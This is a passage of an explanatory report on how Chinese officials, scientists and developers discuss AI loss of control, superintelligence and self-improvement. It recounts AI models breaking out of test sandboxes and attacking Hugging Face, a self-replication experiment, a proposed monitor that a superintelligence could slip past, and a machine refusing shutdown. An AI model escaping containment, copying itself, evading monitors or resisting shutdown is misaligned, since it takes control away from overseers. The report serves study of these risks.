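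The other occasion was Xi's public keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, which Arcesati describes as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Xi asked four questions that Party writers have repeated since, starting with how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think. He then made four proposals, the second of which is headed 强化风险意识，确保安全可控 (roughly "strengthen awareness of risk, ensure safety and controllability"). Under it, Xi called for close attention to AI's 内生和衍生风险 ("intrinsic and derivative risks") and for systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He said AI must remain 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control").

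Specialists in the DigiChina forum disagree about how much to read into this. Arcesati, the most cautious, thinks 失控 probably means AI systems misbehaving in some broad sense, and that neither the speech nor other policy signals make it clear that China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers abroad understand it. The "intrinsic" risks might be flaws in a model's design, which would suggest that leaders do worry about systems behaving unpredictably. But Arcesati also cites an essay, published in *Qiushi* just before the speech, that uses human control more broadly to include preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. The essay is probably Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("Let technology always be humanity's tool"), which appeared under a commentary pen name.

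Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group focuses more on the sentence's placement. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it dutifully in a list. Xi placed it prominently, and he had also discussed AI safety at length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and attributes it to China's technical progress. While Chinese models lagged, decision-makers could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that those models are near the frontier, China has to engage with the concerns of foreign governments and customers if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

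Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. She hardly discusses what goals machines might have.

These readings can all be true, since a government may tighten regulation without holding any theory of why AI misbehaves. Beijing's next actions would help distinguish between them. Arcesati suggests watching whether technical safety research speeds up or regulators simply tighten their control of the industry.

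Later Chinese commentary gives some support to her caution. On 1 December *People's Daily* carried Zhang Hongshi's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) ("Speed up the building of a safe and controllable system for AI development"). Zhang, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, is one of the few writers to give examples of Xi's two categories. Zhang lists model hallucination, data misuse and deepfakes under intrinsic and application risks, and lists system loss of control (系统失控) with malicious misuse as a source of derivative risks to public safety and ethics. If officials generally sort the risks this way, we can infer little about misaligned AI from the word "intrinsic" in Xi's speech. However, Zhang is a provincial academic with no authority over what Xi meant.

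The sentence that Zhang quotes from the speech is about human control but does not contain the word 失控 ("loss of control"). The *Qiushi* website's own commentary, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), was published two days after the speech and does not mention the subject. Its title comes from Xi's image of AI as a swift horse that should run both fast and steadily. Its unnamed commentator lists the risks of AI as biased algorithms, "information cocoons" that trap people in a single point of view, and misuse of data. The omission suggests that Xi's warning about loss of control was not the main message of the speech, since a house commentator would hardly have missed that.

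### An American accident in the Party press

A few days later the Party press had a real incident to discuss, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 24 July the *Qiushi* website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?").

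Most of the commentary explains the alignment problem clearly for general readers. OpenAI's staff had lowered the models' safety restrictions to test how well they could exploit security flaws, but had denied them direct access to the internet. The models found a way onto it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong Yan compares them to a candidate who climbs out of the examination hall and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. The commentary then retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which consumes the Earth to do so. It argues that a system can be dangerous without malice. Checking that every sentence the system produces is harmless does not make its actions safe, because it may combine thousands of small steps into a route that its designers never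 imagined.

This is much closer to the English-language argument than anything quoted from Xi. Zhong Yan also cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, as well as the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan sides with those who think the risk is real.

Zhong Yan blames governments. In this account, the European Union regulates so strictly that it holds back innovation, while the United States lets the market lead and neglects safety, with the OpenAI incident as an example of the result. The reader can infer that China has found the right balance. One accident is weak evidence for that. In August, according to The Straits Times, the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. China and the United States both have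 capable models and imperfect test environments, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, works under Chinese rules, so a market-led American policy cannot be the whole explanation.

Other Party writers drew a different lesson from the same event. In *People's Daily* on 6 August, Meng Fanzhe's *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026) ("Ride the swift horse of AI well") focuses on how the victims investigated the attack. Closed models' safeguards prevented them from helping with the analysis, so Hugging Face's engineers used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that they could run on their own machines. Meng concludes that openness makes AI safer. Neither Meng nor Zhong Yan suggests building such systems more slowly, and Zhong Yan writes that refusing to develop and use AI is "by no means" the answer.

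### The November warning in *Qiushi*

The strongest statement is in Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in the printed journal *Qiushi* (issue 22, 16 November 2026) under the heading 关注人工智能 ("Focus on AI"). *Qiushi* usually states an outside contributor's post but gives none for Qing Yuan (青原), so the name is probably a pen name.

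The warning is one sentence in an article of several thousand characters. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs (已有……迹象) of breaking away from human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major risks that threaten human survival could even appear.

The sentence comes near the end of a paragraph about cross-border risks that no single country can manage alone. The paragraph first lists forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power networks, and military systems that leave commanders less time to decide. In an earlier paragraph, Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already display "continuous self-evolution" (持续自我进化) and that traditional assessment methods cannot predict the limits of their abilities. Qing Yuan does not connect this self-evolution to the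 explosion mentioned later.

Much of the rest is about American conduct and inequality between countries. Qing Yuan says, citing the World Bank, that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan also says that "individual countries", a standard Chinese way of referring to the United States without naming it, restrict exports and form exclusive clubs.

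Readers disagree about the article's importance. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a policy change. The article does not call for AI development to slow down.

TC260 had written about loss of control that threatens human survival more than a year before, in Framework 2.0. But this warning appeared in a journal that officials throughout the Party read for doctrine, which makes it safer for lower-ranking bodies to repeat. Qing Yuan also opens by saying that existing models show signs of escaping control, whereas in 2024 TC260 could not rule out that some future AI would do so. After the incidents of July and August, Qing Yuan's claim was defensible as a statement of fact.

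The article's proposed remedies are much weaker evidence of a shift. Qing Yuan repeats Xi's July sentence about monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, calls for red lines, and asks that industry keep room to experiment. The article argues that because trust between the great powers is low, governments should begin with less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build up from there. This may be realistic diplomacy, but it would leave the gravest danger in the article to the later stages of cooperation. If models already show signs of escaping constraints, that order is hard to justify unless one thinks nothing faster is possible.

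On 27 November the *Qiushi* website published a digest of the article, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Join hands to build a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance"). The editors reprinted the remedies almost in full but left out the account of the challenges, including the sentence on human survival. This suggests that they did not see the warning as the article's main news, though they were not retracting it, since they linked to the original.

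### Evidence of a lower priority

Other official statements from the same months suggest that officials worry less about AI escaping human control than about older threats. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wrote in a government outlet that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for comprehensively strengthening AI security. As The Straits Times describes the essay, the danger is hostile actors using AI that works as intended. A minister of state security would be expected to write about foreign threats, so the essay doesn't show what the rest of the leadership thinks. Still, it explains why Chinese officials might see American appeals to slow down as one-sided, since the models Chen warns about are American.

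Days later China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", as Lee reported. The ministry was rejecting a policy proposal and the motives of the people making it, which officials could do while taking the technical risk seriously. TC260 issued Framework 3.0, with its passage on self-acceleration, in the same month. State media have also published arguments for slowing down. In January People's Daily (2026) printed the scientist Zeng Yi's view that it was better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety. In October The Paper, a state-owned outlet, published Miailhe's argument that the race must slow, provided that China and the United States agree on what neither should do. The ministry seems to object specifically to slowing down on American terms.

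Marxist doctrine is another reason for calm. Marxists traditionally treat machines as products of human labour, and many Party theorists extend this view to AI. In June 2026, *Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿), a journal on the *Qiushi* website, published a group of essays on AI titled *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"). In the first, Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, argues that AI is a new instrument of production, a statistical system without consciousness, values or moral responsibility. Yang rejects the idea that it is a "digital life form" or another mind independent of people, and thinks panic about machines replacing humanity could cloud the country's judgement and lead it into strategic error.

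Yang's argument is weaker than it looks because, as Zhong Yan explained a month later on the same website, a system can be dangerous without consciousness or malice if it pursues a goal and has enough tools. Yang's premise may therefore be right without making AI safe. Yang also writes that machines are changing from passive tools into agents that perceive and decide, a change that makes them hard to supervise. Yang still wants monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so the essay is better evidence of how theorists explain AI than of how many precautions they would accept.

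The second essay of the group, by Wang Xiaowei, is less relaxed but raises different concerns. Wang worries that people who leave writing, research and judgement to machines may lose these abilities, and that people who confide in chatbots may lose patience with one another. Wang cites Marx to argue that technology must not dominate people as a means of increasing capital, and that society should bring it back under public control. Arcesati noticed this wider meaning of human control in the July *Qiushi* essay. In this sense, people can lose control even if every machine obeys its user.

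The most direct evidence on priorities is a late-2025 ranking that Concordia AI reported, in which a state-affiliated think tank gave the escape of AGI medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The ranking shows that informed people near the state had considered the scenario and put other problems first. But it predates Xi's July speech, the attack on Hugging Face and the escape of Kimi K3. Because the think tank based its assessment on timing, events could change it more easily than if it were based on principle.

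CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says Chinese policymakers see AI as a powerful but governable technology. That description fits most of these texts, including the alarming ones. Qing Yuan and TC260 both describe AI that might threaten humanity, then propose ordinary administrative measures such as monitoring, standards, drills and meetings.

### What binds companies

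The texts differ greatly in legal force. A Chinese AI company would learn little about its duties from Xi's speech or *Qiushi*.

| Text | What it contains on control | Force on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | Labels that identify synthetic text, images and sound | Binding rule |
| National standard on the safety of AI agents | Basic safety requirements for agents in use | Mandatory, once in force |
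| Joint guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour | Regulators' instructions, short of a law |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Scenarios and principles on loss of control | Advisory |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | AI always under human control | Political direction for officials |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion and human survival | None |

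The May guidelines come closest to a rule about loss of control. The cyberspace regulator and other agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents, next to data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. This would reduce the harm from an agent that deletes files or spends money without permission, but it would help less against a system that hides what it is doing, because users can only overrule decisions they can see.

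The standard on agents, 智能体应用安全基本要求 ("Basic safety requirements for the application of agents"), could become more important because it is mandatory. Meng wrote in August that the authorities had "handed down" (下达) the standard. Chinese standards bodies commonly use this verb for assigning a project to its drafters, so companies may not yet have had a text to comply with.

Both concern products in use. Lu observes that China still focuses on the safety of applications and makes only modest demands on foundation models. A laboratory that used AI agents to design its next model would probably face few specific obligations until it released something, even though TC260 described this use of AI in the preface to Framework 3.0. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and envisage outside researchers auditing open models. Anthropic has advocated placing independent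 monitors inside AI companies, but the Chinese government has not proposed this.

Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Zhang's December 2026 essay gives an idea of what advisers would like it to include: priority monitoring, audit trails and a human backstop for high-risk systems, and safety requirements at every stage from development to retirement. Zhang was still presenting these as proposals, which suggests that existing rules did not fully cover them.

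### "Safety" as control of information

The most serious objection to taking official safety language at face value comes from China Media Project, which argues that much of the "safety" in Chinese standards is control of information. Its evidence includes the political test questions in the 2025 standard for generative AI, and the overlap between the firms that contributed to such standards and those that signed the December 2024 safety commitments. A model can pass these tests by avoiding forbidden answers, so a pass does not show that anyone could stop the model.

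The texts of 2026 partly support this. The labelling measures, the clearest case of a binding rule in the table, concern content. Qing Yuan's description of the threats that are already real begins with forged recordings of politicians and altered images of historical events, and the speed at which they stir up public opinion. Zhang includes identifying and tracing content among the key safety technologies that China must develop. An official who asks for more money for AI safety could spend it on any of these and stay consistent with the official language.

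But the objection explains what regulators enforce better than what officials believe. The Party defends censorship openly and at length, so it would have little reason to disguise it with TC260's scenarios of self-replicating machines. The May guidelines require developers to be able to interrupt an agent's actions, which has nothing to do with opinions. Labels on synthetic video also protect people from fraud, and many governments that do not censor their press want them too. Chinese regulators have spent decades building the staff, tests and penalties for policing content and have only begun to build the equivalent for machines that act, so it is natural that most of the binding rules come from the older system, regardless of what officials fear most.

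The mandatory standard on agents will test the objection better than another speech would. If it requires companies to prove that people can halt their agents in the middle of a task, the official language about human control will have a legal meaning. If the compulsory tests mostly check for forbidden output, China Media Project's description of chatbot standards will apply to agents as well.

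## What do Chinese scientists and philosophers say about superintelligence?

Chinese scientists and philosophers disagree about superintelligence more openly than officials do. Some have welcomed it as a new stage of evolution, others want to postpone it until it can be made safe, and a third group considers the subject bad science. Two of the scientists who warn about it, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, also lead state-backed laboratories that develop AI. They know the technology well, but it is fair to ask how much their own laboratories do about the danger.

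### Huang Tiejun's "super brain"

Logogram summarises a 2015 article by Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI. Huang argued that nothing fundamental stops engineers from approximating the human brain, either physically or in simulation. Such a machine, he argued, could have faster and more precise parts than a brain, work without rest, cooperate with other machines at any scale and recursively improve itself. He expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

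Huang listed recursive self-improvement as just one of these advantages and did not single it out as a danger. He hoped a "super brain" would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and that humanity would escape its physical limits and merge into the new intelligence's evolution. He admitted this might be too optimistic, and that people might meet either angels or devils. The hopeful version depends on a more intelligent mind also being kinder, which Good had not taken for granted.

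By 2021 Huang was treating self-improvement as a threat. In their joint paper, he and Gao Wen called an intelligence explosion catastrophic by default and traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram finds their remedies muddled. Huang and Gao first call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give machines human values, then say that this would be extremely difficult, and conclude that only a software copy of a whole human brain would work. If that last claim is right, they had no practical method of alignment.

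Huang has since distinguished between sudden risks, such as the first atomic bomb, and gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser, which people find hard to measure. He counts the flood of poor machine-written text as gradual. He thinks people should build stronger defences rather than make AI less powerful, and has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. His doubt seems to be borne out at his own academy, which has not been a major producer of safety research, according to Logogram.

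### Can control keep up with intelligence?

Zhang Bo, who helped start AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, sees a built-in conflict between intelligence and control. He thinks a completely obedient machine cannot become truly intelligent, because intelligence needs some freedom and initiative. He describes the first generation of AI as rigid systems of hand-written rules, and the second as systems that learn from data but are fragile, opaque and hard to control. He wants a third generation that combines knowledge with data and fixes these faults.

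Zhang places the danger much earlier than most writers on superintelligence. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that researchers had expected to lose control only once machines came close to human intelligence. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he said, in Logogram's translation. He meant that people could not reliably predict how neural networks would behave, which is a much weaker condition than being unable to stop a machine. At the time he worried about deepfake fraud but dismissed the risk of AI-made weapons. He has also said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them, and that such machines need restrictions. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, although his warnings are consistent and began early.

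Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that AI safety and capability should improve at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. Drawing that graph would require a unit of safety, and researchers have not agreed on one.

Zhou and his colleagues also proposed a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", which sorts safety methods into three layers. Methods in the lowest layer train a model to behave roughly as intended. Those in the middle layer let people examine the system and intervene in it, and those in the top layer have the system reflect on its own actions and its understanding of human values. Logogram objects that some of these methods, such as ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, are research goals rather than usable tools. It also doubts that SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's main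 example of safety by design, was trained very differently from an ordinary reasoning model. But it credits the laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, a stronger record than Huang's academy has.

If Zhang is right that intelligence requires freedom, Zhou's line will get harder to follow as AI becomes more capable. Zhou's top layer could ease this problem, because a system that is good at reflecting on human values might need less outside control. But people would then be relying on the system's judgement in cases where they could no longer check it.

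### Zeng Yi's case for waiting

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences makes the clearest Chinese case for delay. In *Superintelligence development*, the English version of his *People's Daily* interview published in February 2026, he starts from the uncertainty that superintelligence might turn out "super-malevolent" rather than "super-altruistic", as people hope. He argues that a system with such abilities could amplify even a small deviation in its goals into a catastrophe.

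Zeng thinks current methods, in which engineers repeatedly attack, repair and test a model, can handle ordinary problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation. The main method of teaching values is to have people rate a model's answers and train it to favour the ones they prefer. Zeng expects this to fail for superintelligence. He does not say why in the interview, but a likely reason is that people cannot usefully rate work they no longer understand. He proposes that AI instead develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, so that it is moral rather than merely compliant. Nobody knows how to build this, which is part of the case for waiting.

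Zeng also says that one country could create superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone would require all countries to cooperate. He says countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development, a duty that applies to China as well as the United States. He praises China's own governance initiative, so readers of *People's Daily* could take the interview as support for official policy.

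Zeng was blunter at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* ("The risk that AI replaces humanity and leads to its extinction has always existed", 2026). He said that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI and had not yet found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. He said that AI would never be completely safe however people built it, so they should never let it make decisions for them. He also said that it would be a social disaster if people lost control of their own actions, beginning with AI agents, and that loss of control would come once they wanted to give up their responsibility.

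In one quotation, Zeng says that nobody can build AI that is 数学上可能安全, literally "mathematically possibly safe". He probably meant "provably safe", a common phrase in English-language safety research. The term for agents in the same passage is 代理AI, an unusual and rather literal translation of "agentic AI". Zeng may therefore have been speaking English, in which case the Chinese quotations are translations.

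Zeng's statements in the two appearances are hard to reconcile. In February he wanted to wait until there was a solid foundation for safety, but if AI can never be completely safe, he needs to say how much safety would be enough. His conclusion that people should never let AI decide anything also goes further than his premise, since people rely on the decisions of doctors and pilots, who are not provably safe either. A narrower rule against letting AI make irreversible decisions would fit his argument better.

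### The open letters

Huang Tiejun signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In a mid-2025 interview, Huang claimed that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 because of the pause letter. Logogram considers this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, including its first reasoning model. In the same interview, Huang argued for building shields rather than blunting spears, but did not withdraw his support for the pause. The two positions are compatible if a pause gives people building defenses time to catch up, but Huang does not seem to have made that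 argument.

A second letter in October 2025 called for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence, and *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng about it soon afterwards. A companion volume to a 2026 Fudan University report on superintelligence describes this letter as a statement "prohibiting" (禁止) such research, without mentioning that the proposed ban was temporary. The volume also gives a much less favorable account of the earlier calls for regulation than Huang does. It says that three years on, the calls had produced no clear effect, and competition between models had become fiercer and created new risks.

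### A contract with superintelligence

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University in Shanghai, has written more about superintelligence than anyone else in this group. His team presented *ASI: Minority Report* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) at the Shanghai Forum in April 2025. They cite Good's intelligence explosion and argue that superintelligence is becoming a reality, which they admit is a minority view. They divide the debate into realists and anti-realists, and describe the anti-realists as regarding superintelligence as a figure of speech or a propaganda strategy.

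Later that year Yang reviewed the technical remedies in the article on catastrophic risk. One is the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI", which many consider too idealistic. Yang thinks superalignment has a sound basis but relies on the weak defeating the strong. Two other ideas are to slow the development of superintelligence by feeding models synthetic data until they degrade, and to weaken it through distillation. Yang adds a rule borrowed from moral philosophy, that a superintelligence ordered to shut down should treat "humans as ends" and obey, without arguing or copying itself. But the rule does not explain how to make a machine obey it. A machine that sincerely treated people as ends might even refuse to shut down if it judged that they would be worse off without it.

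*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which the team prepared for the World AI Conference, is the fullest statement of the group's position. The advisers include a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, so the group has contacts in the standards system, though this does not make the text official. The paper rejects the common assumptions that AI develops continuously from narrow to general to super, that its capabilities and risks fall into neat levels, and that it is a tool. Regulators who share these assumptions identify a risk, estimate its likelihood and severity, and then manage it. Yang, Chen and colleagues argue that this procedure fails for superintelligence because nobody can estimate the probabilities, and because the danger comes from the relationship between people and machines and changes the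 people involved.

They call this "spherical risk" (球状风险), after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described human life as lived inside shared spaces, from the "bubble" of two lovers to the "globe" of a nation. Their example is a 36-year-old American who killed himself in 2025 after forming an emotional bond with Google's Gemini chatbot. His father sued Google. In their account, the chatbot had taken a partner's place in the bubble but could not carry a partner's responsibilities. This example weakens their theory. In the Chinese edition, they associate today's AI with "empirical" risks, such as misinformation and misuse, and superintelligence with "ontological" risks, which change how people exist. Gemini is not a superintelligence, so their example implies that today's AI already poses ontological risks.

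Their remedy is an "intelligent contract" between people and machines. In practice, a monitor would watch the system for signs of moral "friction". It would compare how badly the system predicts each new piece of text with how badly a reference model does, and add up the differences:

F = Σ (system's prediction error − reference model's prediction error)

If F passed a threshold set by people, the system would stop and look for conflicting rules. For example, one rule might require it to break down a door to save someone, while another forbids breaking down doors. In classical logic, anything can be derived from a contradiction, so Yang and colleagues use a four-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither. The system would mark the conflict as "both", suspend its decision and send an explanation to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members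 of the public. The committee's ruling would become a new rule for the system. Yang and colleagues want the monitor to catch over 90% of conflicts.

Stopping today's agents when their rules conflict and asking people to decide is sensible. The monitor, however, measures surprise rather than wrongdoing, so it could miss a cruel request in familiar words or flag a harmless poem in an unusual style. Superintelligence poses a worse problem because it would probably predict text better than any reference model people could supply. Its errors would be smaller, so F would be negative and the alarm would never sound.

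The political half of the plan gives each person the same vote as a superintelligence whenever the contract is revised. The authors argue that an unequal contract would be a command, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to obey commands from people too weak to enforce them. But it could ignore an equal contract too, because people would be just as unable to enforce it. The authors start from Thomas Hobbes's social contract, which created a sovereign with a monopoly of force to make people keep their agreements, but their own contract has no such enforcer. They come close to conceding this problem in the conclusion, where they imagine people signing a contract with superintelligence and finding every line open to reinterpretation.

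An "Ethicist AI" would supervise the arrangement. It would map where moral opinions agree and differ, look for settlements that no side could improve on by acting alone, and test the contract against extreme scenarios. Its strongest power would be to call the parties together, since it could not revise the terms itself.

Yang and colleagues devote about one sentence of the main text to self-improvement. They write that superintelligent systems will be capable of "self-optimization and iteration" (自我优化与迭代), and cite an article in *Science* on agents and the next intelligence explosion. They do not discuss how fast this might happen or whether people could interrupt it. This is a serious gap because their contract depends on a machine keeping the rules that the committee gives it, and a system that redesigns itself or builds its successor might not pass those rules on.

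They complain that negotiators take years over a treaty while the technology goes through several generations, yet their own plan needs three years to spread worldwide. To explain why early action matters, they retell the ancient story of the physician Bian Que, who warned a duke about a disease while it was still in the skin. The duke ignored him, and Bian Que fled when the disease reached the bone marrow. The authors match each stage with a response, from ethical guidelines for risks in the skin to legal measures for those in the marrow, although in the story the disease can no longer be treated by then.

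The authors also write that the ultimate aim of choosing which ethical questions to study is to make China strong in science and technology, and they sort the questions by their effect on innovation. They class value alignment, like privacy, as a problem that engineers can largely solve and that is unlikely to cause a social crisis. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that superintelligence might end human control.

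### The self-replication experiment

A different group at Fudan ran the best-known Chinese experiment on loss of control. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), the computer scientist Pan Xudong and colleagues reported that two AI systems could create working copies of themselves without human help. The system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50% of trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 90%. Neither model was among the strongest of its day. In a larger test in 2025, the group reported that 11 of 32 systems succeeded.

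The main criticism is that the researchers told the systems to copy themselves and gave them the tools to do it. The experiment shows that the models could do this, but not that they would do it unprompted. The copying also took place on computers the researchers controlled, whereas a model escaping from a company would have to get past the company's security, find computing power and avoid detection. The title therefore suggests more than the experiment established, but a developer can no longer assume that a model is too weak to copy itself. Self-replication is also different from self-improvement, since a copy is no more capable than the original.

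### The sceptics

Some Chinese researchers objected to the subject long before these experiments. In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long essay on the road to superintelligence, and a Chinese translation spread widely on WeChat the next month. William Wang (王威廉), then at Carnegie Mellon University, responded that June with an article, asking in its title whether the theory of the singularity, the moment when machines overtake people, is science or junk science (垃圾科学). Wang complained of "scientific fantasies", hand-drawn charts with no source or real data, and terms that frightened the public. He traced the idea of a technological singularity to the American science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

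Wang's demand for evidence was reasonable, and much of the writing on superintelligence at the time lacked enough of it. But an idea that comes from fiction can still be true, and Good, a mathematician, had described the intelligence explosion decades before Vinge's 1993 essay.

Other sceptics pointed to the technology's limits. Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua said in 2016 that the singularity had not arrived. He said AI could match people at recognising objects and speech, but researchers were still struggling to achieve "cognitive" intelligence, and "creative" intelligence was further off. His description was fair at the time but is out of date in 2026, when AI already leads part of the work of building new models.

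A more durable objection, which Yang Jianlei raised in the Party press, is that machines have no understanding or consciousness, however well they perform. This objection is stronger against Chinese warnings than against most English-language ones, because Chinese scientists often treat consciousness as part of the danger. Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophic consequences if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识), and Zeng Yi describes superintelligence as a life-like entity that would have its own consciousness. If they mean this literally, a sceptic can dismiss the threat by denying that machines will ever be conscious.

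Logogram thinks Zhang probably uses "consciousness" to mean a combination of a system's long-term goals, its awareness of its own situation and its ability to plan. If so, the sceptic's reply would not address Zhang's argument. Yang Qingfeng's group seems to mean consciousness literally, because the Chinese edition includes first-person experience and self-awareness (自我觉知) in its concept of superintelligence. Zeng's main argument works with either meaning, because it depends on the system's goals.

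## How do Chinese AI developers talk about AI that improves itself?

Chinese AI developers mostly describe self-improvement as a way to get more out of scarce chips and engineers. They discuss it in product launches and plans for robots, often without using the term 递归自我改进 (recursive self-improvement). A smaller number of researchers see the same work as dangerous.

### An engineering goal and a selling point

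Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo models, told the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing in March 2026 that self-evolution was becoming a near-term priority. Luo had earlier expected it to take three to five years but now expected one to two, according to SendTech Times' *China's AI Labs Turn Self-Improving Models Into A Chip-Efficiency Test*. *RSI Arena* (2026) cites a report on MiMo-V2.6 subtitled "Scaling reinforcement learning towards self-improvement". Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward.

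Many of the concrete results concern kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out basic operations such as multiplying tables of numbers. Faster kernels let a company do more with the same chips, which matters to firms that cannot freely buy American ones. MiniMax's M3 model optimised a kernel for Nvidia chips in about 24 hours, a job that takes a human team up to two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max spent about 35 hours on a similar task for Alibaba's own chips. An agent from ByteDance and Tsinghua University produced results 100% faster than existing automated methods. Kernels suit this kind of work because a computer can check their output and measure their speed.

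It is debatable whether kernel work counts as self-improvement. *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (2026) ("Recursive self-improvement: how far has AI come?"), a technical survey by Wang Lingyi on Huxiu, distinguishes recursive self-improvement from recursive improvement, in which AI keeps improving something other than itself. A faster kernel makes the next training run cheaper, but it doesn't make the model that wrote it any better at writing kernels.

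Some Chinese laboratories have come closer to RSI without using the Chinese term for it. Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a September 2025 project at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. Its system recorded how agents used tools in real tasks and fed the records back into training, which the institute called a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环). The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Qian doesn't think either organisation was hiding anything, since any AI company wants to automate coding, whatever it believes about AGI.

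Other developers describe AI that improves itself by acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), said in an interview shortly before the company's stock-market listing that developers first build a "brain" that can handle language and images, then give it hands and feet. The system acts and receives the results as a training signal, which it uses to, as Zhang put it in the machine's voice, "learn again, and modify my model". Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that AI cannot complete a self-improvement loop using only existing data, which contains only what people have already expressed. He says AI that acts in the world could gather new data, build its own training infrastructure and upgrade its own architecture.

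Both men had products to sell, but Qian finds similar ideas among academics and at state laboratories. A self-improvement loop that includes robots would run more slowly than one made only of software, because a program can run a thousand tests overnight, while a robot learning to stack boxes has to make each attempt in real time.

### The five levels of *The Last AI Built by Humans*

*The Last AI Built by Humans* is the most ambitious Chinese attempt to survey the subject. Thirty-five researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua, ByteDance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions posted the preprint on 10 September 2026. Its title recalls I. J. Good's "last invention". The motive is partly financial, since the researchers examine how recursive self-improvement could help with the rising cost of developing advanced models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build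 itself?*

The researchers rank systems by how much of the improvement process the AI directs. The table's middle column draws on The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) and the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026) ("The self-styled last AI built by humans is coming: what is the RSI that is all over the internet?"). The examples in the right column are invented and all involve the same coding model, which is bad at database queries.

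| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
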